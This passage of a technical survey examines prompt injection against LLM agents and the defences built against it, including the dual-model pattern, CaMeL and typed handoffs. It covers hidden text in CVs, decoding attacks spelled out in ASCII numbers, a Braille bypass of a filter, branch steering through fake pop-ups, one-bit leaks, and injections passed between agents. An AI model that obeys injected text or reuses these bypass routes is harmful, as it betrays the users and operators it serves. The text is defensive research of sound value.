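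In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often hidden text changes such a decision. Their screeners had to label each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. The researchers took 150 pairs of real job postings and LinkedIn profiles and added four kinds of hidden text, including direct instructions, invented experience and false notices that the job's requirements had changed. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the candidate's label.

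Averaged over the kinds of attack, the success rate with minimal reasoning was about 91 percent against GPT-5 and 95 percent against GPT-5 Mini. With high reasoning, attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded only 17 to 26 percent of the time, depending on where in the profile the text was. The models ran with their usual randomness, so some labels may have gone up by chance. Newer models would probably do better. But every successful attack produced one of the three permitted labels, so a schema would have accepted all of them.

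Adding a prompt rule to reject cheats roughly halved the rate for GPT-5. Across the models, the rule also led to more rejections of honest candidates.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1 percent. More than 90 percent of these contained no instructions, only lists of skills or invented jobs, typically in white letters on a white page. Training a model to ignore instructions in its data would not help much here, because a list of skills is the kind of data that a screener should use.

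These CVs exploit the fact that the recruiter sees the printed page, while the model gets text that a program extracted from the PDF. One of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues built compares the two and looks for words that appear only in the extracted text. A screener that read images of the pages would avoid most of these differences, although an applicant could still lie in visible text.

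Even without an attacker, valid output is often wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into JSON. All passed its JSON check more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. In a smaller test with three models, enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of the values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

### Strings that reach a database or a shell

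The screener's two values are harmless to the software that stores them. That changes if the recruiter adds a field for the applicant's name, because a name has to be a free string. An applicant can put SQL in the CV, and the model can copy it into the field. The schema accepts the SQL because it is a string. If the program then joins this string to an SQL query, the database will parse it as part of the query.

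This is ordinary SQL injection with a language model in the middle, and a parameterised query stops it as it did in 1998. The programmer may stop thinking of the value as outside text because the company's own model produced it in a format the company specified, but it deserves as much distrust as the stranger's document from which the model derived it.

Separate parameters don't help if one string holds the whole command. Many agents have a database tool with a single field for an SQL query, or a command-line tool with a single field for a shell command. As with the `after_deploy` setting, the schema accepts any program in that field. A safer tool for the recruiter would have one field for a skill from a fixed list and another for minimum years of experience, and ordinary code would build the query. The recruiter could then search by skill and experience, but would need a programmer to add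 any other kind of search.

A compromise is to constrain the query itself. Constrained decoding works with any suitable grammar, so a designer could write one that allows only the few forms of SQL the application needs, as Hansen and Patterson proposed for websites in 2005. The model then could not output a query that deletes a table.

### Whether AI security is a LangSec problem

Max von Hippel and Evan Miyazono took this line of thought furthest in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), where they argued that structured output and tool calls are both inherently problems of language-theoretic security. Developers add features to the parsers for model output piecemeal, and usually run these parsers without isolating them from the rest of the application. An attacker could use prompt injection to make a model output a malformed object that exploits a bug in such a parser. Tool calls connect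 models to databases and command lines, which attackers have exploited for decades.

To estimate how common these features were, they asked Maitai, a company that hosts models and routes requests to them, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 21.2 percent of requests involved structured output and 32.7 percent involved tool calls, with little overlap. So in roughly half of all requests, the model's output went first to a program rather than a person. The figures cover one company's customers in early 2025 and measure how often the features were used, not how often anyone attacked them.

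Von Hippel and Miyazono also surveyed founders of start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, but they call the results anecdotal. Only five founders answered. Four used structured output, four expressed concern about security and one had written a custom parser. Even if the five had been a random sample, four out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

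Their argument doesn't depend on the survey, and it is convincing for tools that accept free strings. They describe attacks in which a prompt injection leads a model to write hostile SQL and the tool runs it unchecked, when it could have required a safe subset of SQL. The argument is less convincing for malformed objects, because constrained decoding makes these much rarer and most of the founders relied on established parsers, which probably have fewer undiscovered bugs than new ones.

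The CV screener is the harder case for them. Nobody can narrow its grammar further, because a screener that can't output `approve` is useless. Some of the policies they want to enforce also aren't about grammar. For example, they want a database tool never to delete data, and an operator can ensure that without parsing anything by giving the tool a database account without delete permission.

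## Passing only typed values out of a model that has read untrusted text, 2023 to 2025

Nobody can rule out that a language model will follow an instruction in the text it reads. Since 2023, several designs for AI assistants have allowed for this by splitting the work between two models. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while a privileged model has tools but never reads that text. The privileged model still needs some information from the text, because an assistant that can't react to an email or a bug report is of little use. The designs differ mainly in how much information they pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one.

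### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, let almost nothing through. Ordinary code called the controller runs both models and stores every piece of untrusted text under a name. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller does so, without showing the email to the privileged model.
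3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user reads the summary.

The privileged model's context contains the names of the variables but never their contents, so it is the same whether the email is friendly or hostile. The variables resemble the placeholders in a parameterised query, because the command is complete before the value goes in.

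For the same reason, the privileged model can't make a decision that depends on what the email says. If the user wants to accept only invitations to online meetings, the privileged model can't check whether a meeting is online. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories and the controller passes the category on after checking that it belongs to the set.

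Willison still called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to persuade the user to, for instance, paste private data into a stranger's website.

### A program written before the data arrives

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap, which Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose Bob asked for a document at a meeting, and the user tells the assistant to send it to him. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract them. An attacker who can edit the notes adds an instruction that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The instruction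 never reaches the privileged model and every step runs as planned, but the document goes to the attacker.

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs a program step by step. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python. For Bob's document, it could look like this:

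```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The program is complete before the notes are read, so nothing in the notes can add a line to it. Researchers call this control-flow integrity. The program determines which tools the assistant can call and in what order, although an `if` in it may depend on untrusted data.

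That alone would not protect Bob's document, because the attack changes a value rather than the program. The interpreter therefore tracks where each value came from. It tags `notes` as a file that other people can edit, and passes the tag on to `address` and `title`, which derive from it. Tags can also list who may read a value. They serve as capabilities, which are permissions to perform specified kinds of action on specified objects, and which give CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") its name.

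Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy for `send_email` might allow recipients the user already trusts and ask the user about anyone else, so the attacker's address would at least trigger a question. But somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and users asked to approve too many emails may stop reading the questions. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged both problems, and Willison quotes their conclusion that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved".

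### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles office work, chat messages, travel and banking with simulated tools, some of which return hostile text. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 83.0 percent of the tasks when nobody attacked it. Attacks on it succeeded 57.7 percent of the time. For CaMeL with the same model, they quoted the published figures of 53.6 percent of tasks completed and no successful attacks, because they could not fully reproduce the results.

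Two later runs completed fewer tasks. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *Twin Agent* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 30.9 percent of tasks with CaMeL and 61.9 percent without a defence. They cut retries from ten to three to save computing time, which probably accounts for about four points of the gap. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 29 of 97 tasks completed. No attack succeeded in either run, including the 629 in the second.

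The privileged model fails some tasks because it has to write the whole program without seeing any of the data. If the user asks it to do whatever the latest email from a colleague requests, it doesn't know which tools the program will need.

CaMeL also uses more tokens. For the median AgentDojo task, Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted 3,643 input tokens and 585 output tokens, compared with 2,004 and 271 for the undefended agent. That is about 1.8 and 2.2 times as many. (Their text gives ratios of 2.82 and 2.73, which don't match these counts.) The averages are 3.6 and 6.1 times as high, so a minority of tasks must use far more tokens than the rest.

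An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security by itself. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached zero with a simple filter, a second model that removed suspicious passages from tool results. They then bypassed their own filter with an attack written in Braille characters, which the filter translated into English. CaMeL's interpreter runs only the program that the privileged model wrote from the user's request, which is a better reason to trust it.

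### Agents that can do less

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, placed these two designs in a family of six. They thought it unlikely that an agent able to do any task could be reliably safe with current language models, so they asked what useful agents could do with less freedom. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. All six patterns still leave an attacker something to change:

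| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action runs, if the text is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | The value for that document |
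| Dual model | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | The text behind the name |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Which action the request leads to, but not the wording of the reply |

In the paper's example of the map-reduce pattern, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and returns only true or false for whether it is an invoice. Another model, which has the email tool, receives the list of matching files. An attacker can get a hostile file onto the list, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker could have achieved the same by submitting a real invoice.

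An opaque variable would not work here, because the agent has to act differently depending on the answer. True and false are safe to show to the privileged model because neither can contain an instruction.

### Numbers and fixed choices instead of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, September 2025) builds a general method on this idea. The quarantined model may send the privileged model integers, floating-point numbers, booleans and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. It may combine several of these into one structure, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff, and constrained decoding keeps the model's output within the schema. The quarantined model can pass free text only in opaque variables.

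A handoff is a typed intermediate representation, a structure of restricted values passed from a model that reads prose to the component that acts. Here that component is also a language model, and it decides what to do next after reading the values, whereas CaMeL's privileged model has to decide everything in advance.

For a bug report, the handoff contains a bug category, an estimate of how large the fix will be, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place has a file, a role (such as "suspected to contain the bug"), and a first and last line. The quarantined model identifies the file by its position in a sorted list of the project's files, because it can't write the file's name, which is free text. Ordinary code then looks up the name.

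### Counting the situations

The protection can be stated exactly. As before, *p* is the trusted prompt, *d* the untrusted text and F the model's calculation. Let *V* be the set of all valid handoffs. The quarantined model turns *d* into some handoff *g*(*d*) in *V*, and the privileged model then computes F(*p* ‖ *g*(*d*)). Whatever the attacker writes,

```
F(p ‖ g(d))  is one of the results  F(p ‖ v)  with v in V
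```

If the trusted prompt is fixed, untrusted text can therefore put the privileged model in at most as many situations as *V* has members. This limit holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model and nobody recognises the attack.

Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent turns each product review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. That gives 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs of scores per review. An engineer can test an agent on every pair, much as with the 48 deployment files, though each test needs several runs because the model's output is partly random.

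The count is for a single handoff. Three in a row allow 121³, or about 1.8 million, sequences. The count also holds only if no untrusted text reaches the privileged model another way. The shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page as ordinary text, so the guarantee protects against hostile reviewers but not hostile sellers.

A bug report needs a much bigger handoff. Suppose that the schema has 12 categories, three sizes of fix and exactly five places in the code, in a project with 4,000 files of up to 5,000 lines each. With six possible roles for each place, the count is:

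```
one place      4,000 × 6 × 5,000 × 5,000  =  6 × 10^11
five places    (6 × 10^11)^5              ≈  7.8 × 10^58
whole handoff  12 × 3 × 7.8 × 10^58       ≈  2.8 × 10^60
```

This is about 2^201, or 10^60, situations, which is too many to test. The handoff therefore carries roughly 201 bits, or 25 bytes. Jacob and colleagues' real schema has 52 categories and eight roles, which would add about four bits.

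### When numbers could spell an instruction

Small size alone can't make the handoff safe, because 25 bytes can hold 25 characters of English text, and some very destructive commands are shorter than that.

The form of the data matters more, because the privileged model receives the attacker's choices as line numbers and category names, under labels that the designer wrote. To follow an instruction hidden there, the model would have to decode the numbers into letters and then obey the result, and its prompt contains no instruction to do either. An instruction in English needs no decoding, and developers have trained the model to follow such instructions.

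A long list of numbers would weaken this argument. In ASCII, 104, 97, 105, 107 and 117 spell "haiku", and models have seen this code many times in training. An attacker who could send hundreds of numbers could spell out a paragraph and hope the model would decode it. Jacob and colleagues call this a decoding attack and cap the length of arrays to prevent it.

A single integer also needs a limit on its size. The same five codes packed into one number make 448310897525, and a long enough integer can encode a whole book. Jacob and colleagues allow any integer in their general list of types, but they restrict review scores to a range. If a designer leaves out the range, the field can carry text again, even though its type in the schema is still "integer".

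Even with the cap, five places in the code contain 15 numbers, enough to spell a word or two. A model is very unlikely to decode them and act on the result, but that is an unproven judgement about models. For the review scores, an engineer can run 121 tests instead of relying on that judgement.

### Three agents with and without types

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an ordinary version and a version with typed handoffs.

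The shopping agent had to buy products matching 500 instructions in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. The researchers used GPT-4o to write reviews, and added an injection to one review of the product the agent was supposed to buy. The injection contained a false warning that the product was illegal and an instruction to leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined model scored each review separately, and the privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews.

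Using the median limits how much one reviewer can change the overall score. If five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8 and the average is 8.2. If a hostile reviewer's 0 replaces one of the 9s, the average falls to 6.4, but the median is still 8. An attacker with many fake accounts could still move the median.

The calendar agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. Hostile recipients asked for the user's whole calendar, which contained a marked secret phrase. In the defended version, the quarantined model turned the recipient's emails into a list of one-hour slots, and the privileged model compared these with the calendar. A description of the meeting stayed in an opaque variable, which the agent copied into the calendar without reading.

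The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of problems in well-known open-source projects. The attack was an extra sentence in the bug report that asked for an unrelated file. The defended version took four steps:

1. A quarantined agent read the bug report, explored a copy of the code and produced the handoff.
2. A planner read the handoff, explored a clean copy of the code and wrote three plans in plain English.
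3. A quarantined judge, which had read the bug report, compared the plans and returned only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent received the handoff and the best plan, and fixed the bug in another clean copy.

The judge's answer multiplies the number of situations by only three, and the planner can write freely because it never sees the bug report. The table gives the results:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
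|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, and the researchers measured them only as a check. They used one fixed attack per agent, and none of the attacks tried to produce a false handoff.

The first two agents showed no measurable loss. Their gains of 0.6 and 1 percentage points amount to three purchases and one meeting, and are probably chance. The bug-fixing agent went from fixing about 123 bugs to 81. A meeting time can be chosen from a list of slots without losing anything important, but a bug report often explains in words what the program should have done, and no field in the handoff can hold that explanation.

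Jacob and colleagues argue that 45 percent is still substantial because an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored 48 percent on SWE-bench Lite. They also report that finding a suitable schema for bugs took considerable testing. A company would have to repeat that testing for each new kind of task.

### Valid values that are false

An attacker who controls the quarantined model can still choose any valid value. For example, a hostile reviewer can get a bad product rated 10. Someone filing a false bug report can direct the agent to a file with nothing wrong in it, and the agent may then alter a working security check while trying to fix it.

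Jacob and colleagues reply that such attacks lie outside their threat model, the set of attacks the design has to stop. They don't count false information as prompt injection because, although it can cause harm, it doesn't change the agent's underlying task. They do list it among the limitations of their method. The distinction is reasonable, and conventional parsers have the same limit, since they would also accept the deployment file that names `us-east` in breach of a contract. In the invoice example, too, the attacker could have told the same lie without any injection.

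However, an injection can make it easier for an attacker to lie. The attacker may only have to instruct the quarantined model to name a certain file, instead of writing a false bug report plausible enough to make the model conclude that the bug is there.

The damage then depends on what the privileged model does with the value. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes a plan with many branches, such as one for closing a cookie pop-up if it appears. A quarantined model looks at the screen and returns the coordinates to click.

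An attacker can manipulate the coordinates that a quarantined model returns, even though they are two integers and so as well typed as the review scores. If the attacker draws a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement, the model returns its position, the agent clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the agent follows a valid branch of its own plan. A policy can't easily prevent it, since a click at a given position may close a window on one screen and delete a file on another. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but found attacks that could defeat each check.

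Tracking the origin of data stops only some false values. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that corrupt data instead of adding instructions. The attacks succeeded 23.1 percent of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies and 49.1 percent of the time against an undefended agent.

### Secrets that leave through permitted replies

Typed values also limit what can leave a system, but less than a designer might expect. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) examines this with machine-checked proofs. It compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never follows instructions in untrusted text. It defines an agent as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

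One plan passes a user's private notes and an attacker's email to the quarantined model, which drafts a reply from both, and then sends the reply directly to the attacker. An injection in the email can't add a tool call to this plan, but it can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, so the notes can leak even though that model has no tools.

CaMeL-style tags stop this leak. The interpreter marks the reply as private because it derives from the private notes, then blocks it from being sent. It also blocks legitimate replies, because they derive from the same notes.

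A second plan keeps the tags but sends no text from the quarantined model. It passes the model a yes-or-no question, then sends the attacker 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both numbers are constants in the program, so neither has a private tag. An injection can make the answer depend on something in the notes, such as whether the user has accepted a job offer, and the attacker then learns one bit.

Leaking one bit may be harmless, but an attacker who can repeat the exchange can learn another bit each time. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags anything that depends on which branch the program took. This should block the leak, though Dongol did not model that mode. Strict mode also blocks more legitimate programs, since almost any `if` on private data restricts what the program can do afterward.

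### Agents that pass text to other agents

Keeping untrusted text out of one privileged model is not enough when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected with CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had its own quarantined model summarise the result, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague.

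The coordinating agent put the summary inside its English request to the messaging agent, joining a command and a stranger's text into one string, as the careless login query did. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the summary. The summary still contained an injection planted in the database, so the messaging agent wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

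Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0 percent with the two channels. The small difference between the last two suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap, though a determined attacker would look for it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the two channels, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

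### Short hints in place of types

In July 2026, some of the Berkeley researchers behind the typed handoffs tried a looser restriction. In Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues let the model that reads the bug report send hints in ordinary English, each at most 100 characters long, to the model that edits the code. The reading model also receives a record of what the editing model has done so far, so it can leave out information the editing model already has.

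The reasoning is that a useful hint can be short, while a successful attack on a strong model usually takes many words. A detector also checks each hint for injections, and the editing model's prompt contains a warning to treat hints only as background information.

With GPT-5.2, Twin Agent fixed 62.5 percent of 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, about the same as the undefended agent's 61.2 percent. A version with no communication between the two models fixed none. In an earlier test with the same model, adding typed handoffs to an undefended agent lowered its score by about 23 points, although that test used a different agent and a different selection of bugs. Standard attacks succeeded 97.0 percent of the time against the undefended agent and never against Twin Agent.

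Hu and colleagues then attacked Twin Agent with knowledge of its design. They used an automated attacker to search for short hints that might work, then used prompt injection to make the reading model copy them word for word. The reading model copied the hints every time, and the editing model carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7 percent. When the researchers repeated those 11 cases five times each, the attack never worked again, so success seems to depend on randomness in the models' output.

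Hu and colleagues say that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee. A hint, like the 100-character `after_deploy` setting, has too many possible values to test, and many of them are instructions in English. If each attempt had a 4.7 percent chance of success, an attacker who filed 15 bug reports would have about an even chance of getting at least one harmful change into the code.

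## How coding agents load configuration written in prose, 2024 to 2026

Coding agents load instruction files when a session starts and pass the text straight to the model that has the tools and edits the code. Designers can keep a stranger's bug report away from that model, but not an instruction file, because the file exists to tell the model how to work.

### Who writes the instructions

The most widely shared format is AGENTS.md, a Markdown file (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) that usually sits in the top folder of a project's repository. OpenAI adopted the name for its Codex agent in May 2025, and more than 60,000 open-source projects now use the format, according to the AGENTS.md website. The website's sample file includes the line "Add or update tests for the code you change, even if nobody asked."

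The format has no schema or required fields. The website calls it "just standard Markdown" and lets writers use any headings. A Markdown parser can't reject a file either, since every text is valid Markdown.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md. The code editor Cursor used a file called `.cursorrules`, which began to appear in repositories in 2024, according to *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026). Cursor now recommends AGENTS.md instead, and also has a folder for separate rules. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing a release. Its main file starts with a name and a description in YAML, and the agent reads the rest only when a task seems to call for it.

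Agents also receive prose from the makers of their tools. Many connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each tool comes with a schema for its parameters and a description in English. The schema limits the parameters, but the description can be any text. In Bolin's example, a tool named `get-forecast` takes a latitude and a longitude, but its description is "Get weather alerts for a US state". A service can also change its list of tools during a session.

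These texts have very different authors:

| Text | Usual author |
|---|---|
| Instruction file in the repository | Anyone whose changes the project accepts |
| Instruction file in the user's home folder | The user |
| Instruction file for a whole company | The IT department |
| Skill | The project's team or an outside developer |
| Tool description | The developer of the service |
| Memory notes | The agent itself |

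The last row refers to a Claude Code feature that lets the model save notes about a project. The harness loads up to 200 lines of these notes into every later session.

### From folder to context

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* sets out how Codex finds its instructions:

1. Codex looks in the user's own Codex folder for a file named `AGENTS.override.md`. If there isn't one, it takes `AGENTS.md`.
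2. It finds the top folder of the repository and works down to the folder where the user started it. It takes at most one file from each folder, and again prefers the override.
3. It joins the files in that order, with blank lines between them, and stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB (roughly 32,000 characters of English).

Codex then adds the joined text to the model's context as a `user`-role message, before the user's typed request. InfoQ (2026) also lists AGENTS.md as part of this input.

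Claude Code searches more widely, according to Anthropic, starting at the top of the computer's file system rather than the top of the repository and collecting every `CLAUDE.md` on the way down to the current folder. After each one it adds any `CLAUDE.local.md`, which holds personal notes the user doesn't share. If it finds neither kind, it reads the `AGENTS.md` files instead, which it could not do directly until the second half of 2026. A file can import others by name, and those can import more, up to four levels deep. The harness delivers all this as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the operator's own instructions. It loads a subfolder's files later, when the model first works with something there.

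Both agents load the file closest to the working directory last. OpenAI's documentation says that later files override earlier ones because they come later. When a program overrides one JSON setting with another, its code discards the losing value. Codex keeps both instructions in the context, and the later one wins only if the model has learned to prefer it. Anthropic doesn't promise that the later instruction will win. Its documentation calls these files "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

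Coding agents ask users to approve little of the prose they load. The first time a project's CLAUDE.md imports files from outside the working folder, Claude Code lists the files and asks for permission. Anthropic says this protects users from files that other people commit to a shared project. Claude Code asks only about these imports, not about text written directly in the project's CLAUDE.md. Codex users can mark a whole project as untrusted. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex then skips the project's settings, hooks and command rules, but the page doesn't list AGENTS.md among the things skipped.

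### One repository, several sets of instructions

OpenAI's documentation has an example of a project with a folder for its payments service:

```
AGENTS.md
services/
└─ payments/
   ├─ AGENTS.md
   └─ AGENTS.override.md
```

The payments folder's `AGENTS.override.md` contains a rule never to rotate API keys (replace the passwords that programs use) without notifying the security team's channel. If a developer starts Codex in that folder, it loads the top-level `AGENTS.md` and the override, but ignores the folder's own `AGENTS.md`. Claude Code loads both `AGENTS.md` files there but never reads `AGENTS.override.md`, so its model doesn't receive the rule about keys.

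Which instruction files load can also depend on the folder where the agent starts. If a developer starts Codex at the top of the repository and asks for a change to the payments code, Codex automatically loads only the top-level file. Claude Code also loads the payments folder's file once the model opens a file in that folder. The AGENTS.md website describes a third rule, under which the instruction file closest to the edited code takes precedence wherever the agent started.

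Two people using the same agent can get different instructions. If a team relies on AGENTS.md and one member creates a `CLAUDE.local.md` to record a preference, Claude Code by default stops reading AGENTS.md for that person, because it has found one of its own instruction files. Claude Code also removes certain comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, but the model receives them if it opens the file itself.

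These are ordinary parser differentials, since fixed code decides which files to load. The vendors could remove them by agreeing on one procedure.

### The settings file next door

Both agents also have conventional settings files. Claude Code's are in strict JSON, so a stray comma is an error, and they have a public schema. The copy of the schema on SchemaStore requires each permission rule to match a fixed pattern. For example, `Bash(npm run build)` names the command-line tool and one command for it. A rule with a misspelt tool name fails the check.

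If the same setting appears in several files, Anthropic gives a fixed order. The company's settings come first, followed by the command line, the user's private settings for the project, the project's shared settings and the user's general settings. Code applies that order, so every session with the same files and options gets the same value. (Most lists are an exception, because the harness merges them.)

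Claude Code shows an error message when it finds a broken settings file in an interactive session. In an unattended run, no one is there to see the error, so it generally skips the broken part and continues. A stray comma in a project's shared settings file could therefore remove any rules there that forbid certain commands. Claude Code treats the company's own settings more strictly.

Some files combine prose with parsed fields. A Claude Code rule is a Markdown file that can begin with YAML limiting it to certain folders. If the YAML has a syntax error, the harness loads the rule for the whole project. It also silently ignores any YAML field it doesn't recognize, as early Kubernetes did with the misspelled field `replica`.

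Parsing doesn't make these settings harmless. Both agents support hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before each tool call. A hook has the same weakness as the `after_deploy` field, because both are valid strings that hold a program. Hooks are also more reliable for an attacker than prose, because the harness runs them whatever the model does.

The vendors therefore check where a setting comes from. Codex loads a repository's hooks only if the user trusts the project. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists keys that Codex ignores in a repository's settings even in a trusted project, with a warning at startup. One is `openai_base_url`, the address where Codex sends model requests. Claude Code holds back a repository's `allow` rules until the user trusts the folder, but applies its `deny` rules at once, since a stranger who can only add restrictions can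 do less damage. Since a 2026 update, a repository can no longer switch off permission prompts altogether.

### What developers write

Developers use the prose files far more than the parsed ones. Galster and colleagues searched 32,564 established software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found configuration for AI coding tools in 2,853 of them by February 2026. Of these, about 91 percent had an instruction file, 10 percent had a settings file, and 1.5 percent (42 projects) had hooks. The search covered only files shared in repositories, so it missed any that developers keep in their home folders.

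The same study found 601 skills. Skills can include programs, but 86 percent of these contained only instructions, with no scripts or other extra material. Nearly 600 projects had more than one type of instruction file. Some avoided duplication by making one file point to another, and in 301 cases a CLAUDE.md pointed to AGENTS.md.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 prose configuration files for coding agents, collected from 1,925 repositories by November 2025. Their median length was between 336 and 535 words, depending on the agent. On a standard readability test, the median CLAUDE.md scored about as hard to read as an academic or legal document, though the test was designed for ordinary prose and probably handles commands and file names poorly.

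Developers treat these files as configuration that they keep updating. Between 59 and 67 percent of the files had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes), and a typical change to a CLAUDE.md added 57 words. The median deletion was under 15 words for every agent, so the files tend to grow.

Of 332 CLAUDE.md files that researchers labelled by hand, three quarters gave instructions for testing, 62 percent explained how to build or run the program, and only 14.5 percent mentioned security. Most of these files therefore contain commands for the agent to run. According to the AGENTS.md website, agents will try to run the tests a file lists, even if the user hasn't asked them to.

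### Contradictions without an attacker

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, June 2026) examined the instruction files of 100 popular projects for common faults and found that 91 files had at least one. The most frequent fault was repeating style rules that other software already enforces, which wastes space and does little harm.

Contradictions are more serious. The researchers used a language model to flag 28 files with instructions that seemed to conflict, and one researcher confirmed 16 of them. One of these files contained an instruction to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and a later one to create them in `packages/components`.

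No attacker wrote that file, and each instruction is clear on its own. But one agent may follow the first and another the second, and the same agent may choose differently from one session to the next. A JSON file that sets `retries` twice is less of a problem, because any one parser will normally keep the same value every time and an engineer can find out which one.

The true number of contradictions is probably higher than 16 in 100, because the manual check removed false alarms but couldn't add conflicts that the model had missed. The study also took only one file from each project's top folder, so it could not detect conflicts with files in subfolders. Claude Code has since added a command that asks the model to look for contradictory and outdated instructions. This should help, although 12 of the model's 28 reports in the study were wrong.

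Outdated instructions are harder to count. As a rough measure, dos Santos and colleagues looked for files unchanged since their creation and found 24. All 24 projects had continued to develop, two of them through more than 1,500 commits. An old file can still be correct, but after that many changes to the code, some of its statements are probably wrong, and an agent that follows them exactly will do the wrong thing.

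### A file that the agent is supposed to obey

Most defences against prompt injection try to make a model follow its instructions and ignore any that appear in data. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md doesn't fit either category. StruQ, for example, trains a model to take instructions only from the prompt section of its input. The better this training works, the more reliably the model will ignore AGENTS.md if the harness puts it in the data section, so it won't run the tests that the file asks for. If the harness puts the file in the prompt section, the model will just as reliably follow every instruction in it, including any that a stranger added.

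Other defences have the same problem. A detector that looks for instructions in outside text would probably flag every harmless AGENTS.md, since the file consists of instructions. A quarantined model could read the file and pass on only numbers and choices from a fixed list, but that list is unlikely to include adding tests "even if nobody asked".

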